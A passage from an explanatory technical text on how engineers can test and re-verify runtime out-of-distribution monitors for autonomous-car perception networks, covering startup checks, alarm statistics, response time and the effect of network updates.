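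The startup test could use two stored images, one that the monitor should accept and one that it should reject. The second is essential because a monitor stuck on "no alarm" would pass the first. The result should reach the software that triggers the fallback, since a broken connection there would be as dangerous as a stuck monitor. During the drive, the monitor can send a numbered message for every frame, including frames without an alarm. If a message is late or repeats an old number, the car treats the monitor as broken.

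Stored images do not pass through the lens, so this test would not reveal a camera that has slipped out of position. Statistics from normal driving can help detect such faults. If a monitor averages one false alarm every two hours and the alarms are independent, the probability of none in 20 hours is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Going that long without an alarm is a reason to inspect the monitor, even though no single frame looked wrong.

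Engineers can also check the monitor's response time. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on OOD detection report computation time, and even fewer report the worst case. A safety mechanism must meet its deadline every time, so an average is not enough. FAME has an advantage because each of its rules needs a fixed amount of work per frame. Yang and Wang found that it used less than 0.1% of the processor time that YOLOv4 used. EvoEye needs 2.49 milliseconds on a server processor, which leaves a large margin, but Cheng and colleagues do not give a worst case for a car's computer. In *Trust Your Generator*, one type of generator was slow because it builds each image in many steps.

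### After a change to the perception network

Carmakers update perception networks regularly, but a monitor's test results apply to the network it was tested with. Henriksson and colleagues found that a monitor's quality can change markedly even when the network's accuracy hardly does. Hodge and colleagues note that a change in the environment may force developers to retrain the network and the OOD detector and to revise the safety case.

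How much work a new network requires depends on the monitor. FAME's rules can stay the same, but if the new network typically gives a clearly visible pedestrian a confidence of 0.75 instead of 0.85, the limit of 0.8 will cause constant alarms. The generator and monitor in *Trust Your Generator* were trained on one classifier's features and need retraining. EvoEye would need new simulated drives, because a different network makes the car behave differently. EvoEye's retraining also changes the monitor, so earlier test results no longer apply.

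When developers replace a network, they can reuse only the recorded failures that the new network also gets wrong. If it handles 200 of 299 recorded failures correctly, 99 remain. A monitor that catches all 99 has a proven miss rate of at most 3%, but only for failures that the two networks share. To find failures that only the new network makes, developers have to run it on all their recordings and compare its output with correct labels.

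New driving alone would rarely be enough to verify the monitor. If a carmaker updates its network every three months, a fleet of 100 test cars covers about 72,000 hours with each version. If the network fails once per 1,000 hours, that yields about 72 failures. Even if the monitor caught all of them, the developers could claim only that its miss rate was below about 4% before the next update replaced the network.
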